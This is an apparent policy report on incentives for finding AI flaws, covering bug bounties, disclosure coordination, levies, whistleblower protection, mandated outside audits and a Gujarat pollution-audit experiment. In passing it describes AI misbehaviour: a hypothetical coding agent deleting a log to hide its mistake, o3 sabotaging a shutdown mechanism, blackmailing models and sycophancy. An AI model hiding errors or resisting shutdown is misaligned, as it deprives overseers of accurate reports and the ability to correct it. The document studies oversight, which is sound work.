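A bounty works best when one person can prove one flaw. Paying $500 for every flattering reply from an AI model would be foolish. Holmström and Milgrom's model suggests that a salary may suit hard-to-measure work better. A blank in the table's reward column is therefore weak evidence that a failure is being neglected.

If a class of failures is merely unsuited to bounties, however, somebody should be paying for the work in another way. Donors support METR's work on misaligned behaviour, and the British government funds its own institute to study it. This objection therefore largely holds for this class, though most of the work depends on developers granting access.

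The argument is weaker for flattery, where the lack of a bounty wasn't the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, three years before OpenAI's faulty update. OpenAI could have built one too without offering a bounty. It was already working on such tests but hadn't made them part of its launch process.

### Can incident counts show neglect?

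The mismatch that Piao and colleagues found between recorded incidents and bounty rules seems to support the claim but doesn't prove it, because the incidents come largely from news reports, which over-represent the harms that journalists notice. The stories about ChatGPT have the same bias, since reporters choose striking cases.

The claim doesn't depend on news reports alone. OpenAI's estimates come from its own traffic, and Sharma and colleagues used conversations that no journalist had selected. Both show that rare problems can affect many people. But neither is enough to rank the classes by harm, because a user may be in distress without the chatbot having made things worse. OpenAI also warns that its figures could change considerably as its methods improve, and the clinicians it consulted agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a response was acceptable.

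News coverage may also understate slow harms. A person who gradually hands every decision to a chatbot produces no event for a reporter to describe. Incident counts can therefore be useful for deciding where to look, but they can't establish that one class of failure deserves ten times as much money as another.

### Money, access or measurement?

One way to tell the causes of neglect apart is to ask what would happen if someone offered ten times the reward tomorrow.

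Finders would report plenty of jailbreaks on poorly protected models, but the developers are unwilling to pay for the reports and act on them. Incentives are also the main problem for discrimination and false information, which outsiders can often test for but are rarely paid to report.

Prize money would draw more people into looking for misaligned behaviour, as Palisade's small prizes and OpenAI's $500,000 challenge both did. But a larger prize wouldn't let contestants see any more of a leading commercial model's reasoning or training, so lack of access limits this work more than lack of money does.

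Flattery is hard to expose for two reasons. Outsiders can't see other people's conversations, and the developer, which can, earns more when users keep coming back. Paying outsiders wouldn't give them that access or change the developer's incentive. Failures between agents are hard to expose mainly because testers lack a method. They can't yet reliably tell which failures the interaction caused or whether a simulation resembles real use.

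These judgments could be wrong, because developers don't publish what they spend on looking for each class of flaw, or most of what they find. Suppose a company pays outsiders $1 million for finding data leaks and nothing for finding deception, but spends $50 million on staff who look for deception. Anyone who saw only the bounties would wrongly conclude that the company cared more about data leaks. Confidentiality agreements also hide some of the outside work. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* recommends that developers study whether their safety bounties help at all, and says the effect may be negligible. To test these judgments properly, outsiders would need to know the hours worked on each class, the number and severity of the flaws found, and how many the developer already knew about.

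## Which changes to the incentives have been proposed, and would they work?

Reformers want to make flaws easier to report, pay for the kinds that bounties leave out, protect the people who find them, and stop AI developers from choosing their own testers. Some of these changes would probably help, but nobody has tested most of them on AI. The best evidence comes from an experiment on factory pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. When the experiment changed who chose and paid the auditors and added checks on their work, false reports fell by about 80 percent.

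### Standard reports, wider programmes and a coordination centre

Longpre and 33 co-authors made three proposals in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which Longpre and Appel summarise.

One proposal is for finders to use a standard flaw report, which would reduce the time they spend on paperwork. The report would identify the system, explain how to reproduce the flaw and name the policy the flaw violates. Finders would also follow rules of engagement that define good-faith testing. These changes would take little effort, and the FLARE-AI form already covers much of what is proposed. The main objection, as with FLARE-AI, is that easier reporting brings more bad reports. Requiring steps to reproduce the flaw helps, because software can test some reports before a person reads them.

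The second proposal would have developers accept reports of safety and trustworthiness flaws as well as security flaws. Developers would let finders report anonymously and stay in touch during the repair, and would promise not to sue anyone who followed the rules. They could also pay bounties for these flaws. These changes would raise the chance of acceptance and lower the legal risk in the formula for a finder's expected return.

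The cost is mostly staff time for triage, but companies may have other reasons to refuse. Kucenko and colleagues cite the AI scientist Lance Eliot, who says companies may fear that a bounty for bias looks like an admission of bias. A report could also show that the company needs to rebuild a model with new data or withdraw it. A company that would rather not know about such a flaw won't open a programme voluntarily. One reply is that users and journalists may find the flaw anyway, so the company would do better to hear about it first.

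The third proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would report each transferable flaw to every affected developer and to the hosting services and app makers that use their models. It would set a publication date for sensitive flaws and consider requests for more time. With such a center, Barton-Cooper could have sent one report instead of contacting seven developers. The idea is practical, since the CERT Coordination Center already does similar work for software.

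A centre that stored working jailbreaks would attract thieves. FLARE-AI avoids this risk by keeping no copies, but as a result it can't follow up with a developer that ignores a report. A centre could instead keep only a summary of each flaw, the list of recipients and the deadline, and leave the full method with the finder. It still couldn't force anyone to fix a flaw, but it could publish the names of companies that hadn't replied.

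### Paying for rare or misaligned behaviour

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that developers try bounties for bias and safety problems, because outsiders had too little incentive to look for them and no formal way to report them. It also warned that some problems would be hard to find even with a bounty. More recently, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* proposed paying for reports of harmful scheming, such as a model blackmailing its user. It also recommended that developers publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, so that finders waste less time.

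Suppose a finder submits a transcript in which a coding agent deletes a log to hide its mistake, and the agent never does it again. The finder could have invented the transcript or provoked the behaviour with an earlier instruction. If the agent ran on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to check its records for signs of either. A downloaded model may leave the developer no such records. Even a genuine transcript can't show how often the agent does this.

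Palisade's Misalignment Bounty dealt with part of this problem. The organisers ran each submitted scenario with an agent built on OpenAI's o3 model, used another model to look for genuine misalignment in the records, and then examined all the examples themselves. But Turtayev and colleagues didn't test whether small changes to the prompts made the behaviour disappear. They also cite an earlier experiment in which o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs. At that rate, a reviewer would need 42 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the sabotage at least once.

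A developer could pay in two steps. For example, it might pay $500 for a transcript it can authenticate, and another $20,000 if its own reruns or records reveal a pattern. The finder would no longer have to pay for thousands of runs. If one authenticated transcript in five led to the second payment, the finder would earn an average of $4,500 for each.

But the developer could save $20,000 by not looking hard. Kucenko and colleagues suggest exploring whether outside platforms could mediate fairly between companies and bounty hunters. A mediator would need access to the developer's records to settle this kind of dispute, and ideally would not depend on the developer for income.

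Money also can't make up for limited access to the model. Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties* suggests giving participants extra tools, such as the ability to see activity inside the model or train it further. This would make a bounty for finding deception by a model more useful, but the developer would have to screen participants, because the same tools could help someone remove the model's safeguards.

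### Pooled and public funding

A transferable flaw creates a free-rider problem. Suppose it takes $30,000 of work to find a flaw that affects seven developers, and finding it would save each of them $10,000. No developer would pay for the search alone, although it would save the seven $70,000 in total. A shared fund could pay for it.

Illinois already has a levy that could serve as a model. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the state can charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering its new AI law. The law counts a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. If ten developers each had $500 million in revenue, a 0.1 percent levy on it would raise $5 million a year, about what METR said each of its main lines of work could use.

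Whoever ran the fund would decide which flaws got attention, and might favour fashionable ones or give in to lobbying. Several funders would reduce this risk. Donors already fund METR's work and British taxpayers fund AISI's, so a bad decision by one funder needn't stop all the testing.

New funding would probably help most with discrimination and false information, where the main obstacle is pay, and less with misaligned behaviour, where the main obstacle is access.

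### A safe harbour in law

A law could protect a tester from every developer at once, which a company's safe harbour can't do. The Federation of American Scientists has asked Congress for this protection and for AI safety bounties. The protection would have to come from Congress because states can't change federal anti-hacking or copyright law.

A law protecting testers would cost the public little, and developers would lose a legal threat that they rarely carry out. The law would have to cover more than security research, and it could exclude attackers by protecting only people who follow the rules of engagement.

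The effect on testing might still be modest, since the evidence from software bounties is mixed and protection from lawsuits wouldn't stop a developer from suspending a tester's account. Lawmakers could require developers to explain suspensions and hear appeals, but they would struggle to justify forcing a developer to keep answering thousands of questions about weapons.

### Protecting and paying employees

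A developer's employees can see flaws that no bounty hunter could find. The Illinois law bars developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop covered employees from disclosing violations of the law. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to report problems internally. In September 2026, California passed a law that extends protection to employees of registered AI auditors, barring the auditors from punishing them for certain kinds of whistleblowing, according to CalMatters.

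These protections have gaps. An employee in Illinois who reveals that a chatbot flatters vulnerable users may not be covered, because the law concerns catastrophic risks and the flattery may not violate it.

Unlike protection from penalties, a cash award would give whistleblowers a positive reason to speak up. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* suggests considering large payments to people who expose serious risks inside AI companies. Similarly, the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers who report financial misconduct 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million.

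Illinois's maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so the same percentages would produce awards of $100,000 to $900,000 at most. A senior engineer could easily own company shares worth more than that, and might never work for a leading developer again after reporting a violation. Basing awards on fines would also mean paying nothing for reports of a dangerous flaw that broke no law.

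Whistleblower awards might tempt some employees to wait until a small problem becomes a punishable one. An agency could discourage this by paying more for early warnings. Developers would also worry about employees copying secrets, so awards should go to people who report confidentially to the authorities. Nobody has good evidence yet on how AI company employees would respond.

### Required outside evaluation

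Some governments now want outsiders to check developers' work. The table shows who would do the checking.

| Rules | Who qualifies | Who chooses | Who pays | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Independent evaluators with relevant expertise and good information security | The developer | Not specified, but the developer provides access and computing | Applies to developers that have signed |
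| Illinois law | An independent auditor with expertise in the safety of advanced models | The developer | The developer, which hires the auditor | Audits begin in 2028 |
| California framework | Organisations that the state designates | Presumably the company seeking an audit | Presumably the same company | Voluntary, from January 2027 |

The EU code goes furthest on testing the models themselves. Signing is optional, and the European Commission says the code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories must arrange outside tests as well as their own. The four risks to assess are CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Loss of control includes risks from deception and misalignment, so the code covers a class of flaw that bounties rarely pay for.

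The code requires evaluators to be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the developer. They should get adequate access, which may include the model's reasoning, its internals and a version with the fewest safeguards. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The code also bars developers from storing or analysing the evaluators' test runs without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass a particular test.

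A developer can skip outside evaluation in two cases, if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been assessed, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. A public call open for 20 business days can count as a search. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it could also benefit a developer that made the work unattractive. That developer would still have to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

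No US state yet has an independent audit requirement in force. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* reports that New York requires a single audit, but the law firm Cooley (2026) says that neither New York nor California requires independent audits of developers' compliance programmes.

The Illinois audits will check whether developers comply with the law and have adequate internal controls. Developers must publish a redacted copy of each report within 30 days of receiving it. But as NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) points out, the audits judge each developer against its own standards. A developer that promises few tests could pass more easily than one that promises many.

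California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing in September (StateScoop, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). One creates a voluntary framework for third-party AI auditors. The other sets up a registry and bars unregistered auditors from offering AI audits, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Another California proposal, the Assure Act, would place outside auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

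Business groups object that auditors have no agreed standards to apply. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, warned that Illinois was asking private companies to make highly subjective judgements about safety. The California Chamber of Commerce called the registry premature for a similar reason, according to Citizen Portal. Supporters reply that companies already rely on audited accounts, and that California's framework includes a process for writing standards. Transparency Coalition adds that dishonesty can destroy an auditor, as it destroyed Arthur Andersen, which had approved the accounts of Enron, a fraudulent energy company. But the risk of ruin didn't stop Andersen, and it deters auditors even less when nobody can tell whether they were wrong.

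### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat's factories also used to choose their own auditors. From 1996, those with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor to visit three times a year, measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the system was largely corrupt. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost around 40,000. Some auditors apparently didn't take all the measurements.

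In 2009 the researchers and the regulator selected about half of 473 factories at random and changed the rules for them for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
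- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old rules, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. The new rules reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules. This suggests that the incentives reduced the false reports, rather than a better group of auditors.

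Average pollution from the factories also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly because the dirtiest factories improved. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the average effect, and when the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the fall was 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300.

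The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the factories got them as a package. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect, but this evidence is weaker because the researchers didn't randomize the bonuses separately.

### Would the same rules work for AI?

From 2028, developers in Illinois will choose and pay their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did, which creates a similar conflict of interest. A state could instead choose auditors from a register and pay them from a levy on developers. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing income if they gave a developer bad news.

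Random assignment would be harder for AI than in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, because few organisations can test a leading model for deception. AI evaluators also need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have a lot to learn about each company, so a state might assign an evaluator for three years instead of one. Developers would worry about giving strangers access to unreleased models, but the state could let them reject an evaluator for a documented security reason.

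The biggest difference is that auditors of AI models would be harder to check. In Gujarat, an engineer could measure the same chimney with the same kind of equipment and see whether the auditor's number was plausible. There is no agreed way to measure how likely a model is to deceive people or escape control.

Honest evaluators can disagree even when they use the same test. Suppose a model sabotages one task in 1,000, and two evaluators each give it 1,000 tasks. Each has about a 37 percent chance of seeing no sabotage, and there is about a 46 percent chance that only one of them sees it. If evaluators were paid a bonus for matching results, honest ones would often lose it through bad luck. The bonus would also encourage evaluators to copy each other's methods, although different methods might reveal more flaws.

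Accuracy bonuses could work for the parts of an AI audit that are easier to check. For example, a second auditor can rerun a jailbreak, or count the incidents in a developer's records and compare the total with the number the developer reported.

A regulator could test whether evaluators can detect deception by planting flaws. It could ask a developer to train a copy of a model to hide a particular goal, then see which evaluators discover it. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument for a similar method, in which an employer secretly changes something and watches whether the inspector reports it. Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, and evaluators might learn to look for the kind that regulators plant. But the method could still expose careless evaluators, even if no one knows the true risk of the original model.

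Accurate audits probably changed the factories' behaviour because the regulator was willing to punish serious violations. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70 percent of the time. In Illinois, the maximum fine for a first violation is less than 0.2 percent of any large developer's annual revenue. Bad publicity from a published audit might cost a developer more than the fine, if the redacted version still lets the public understand what the auditor found.
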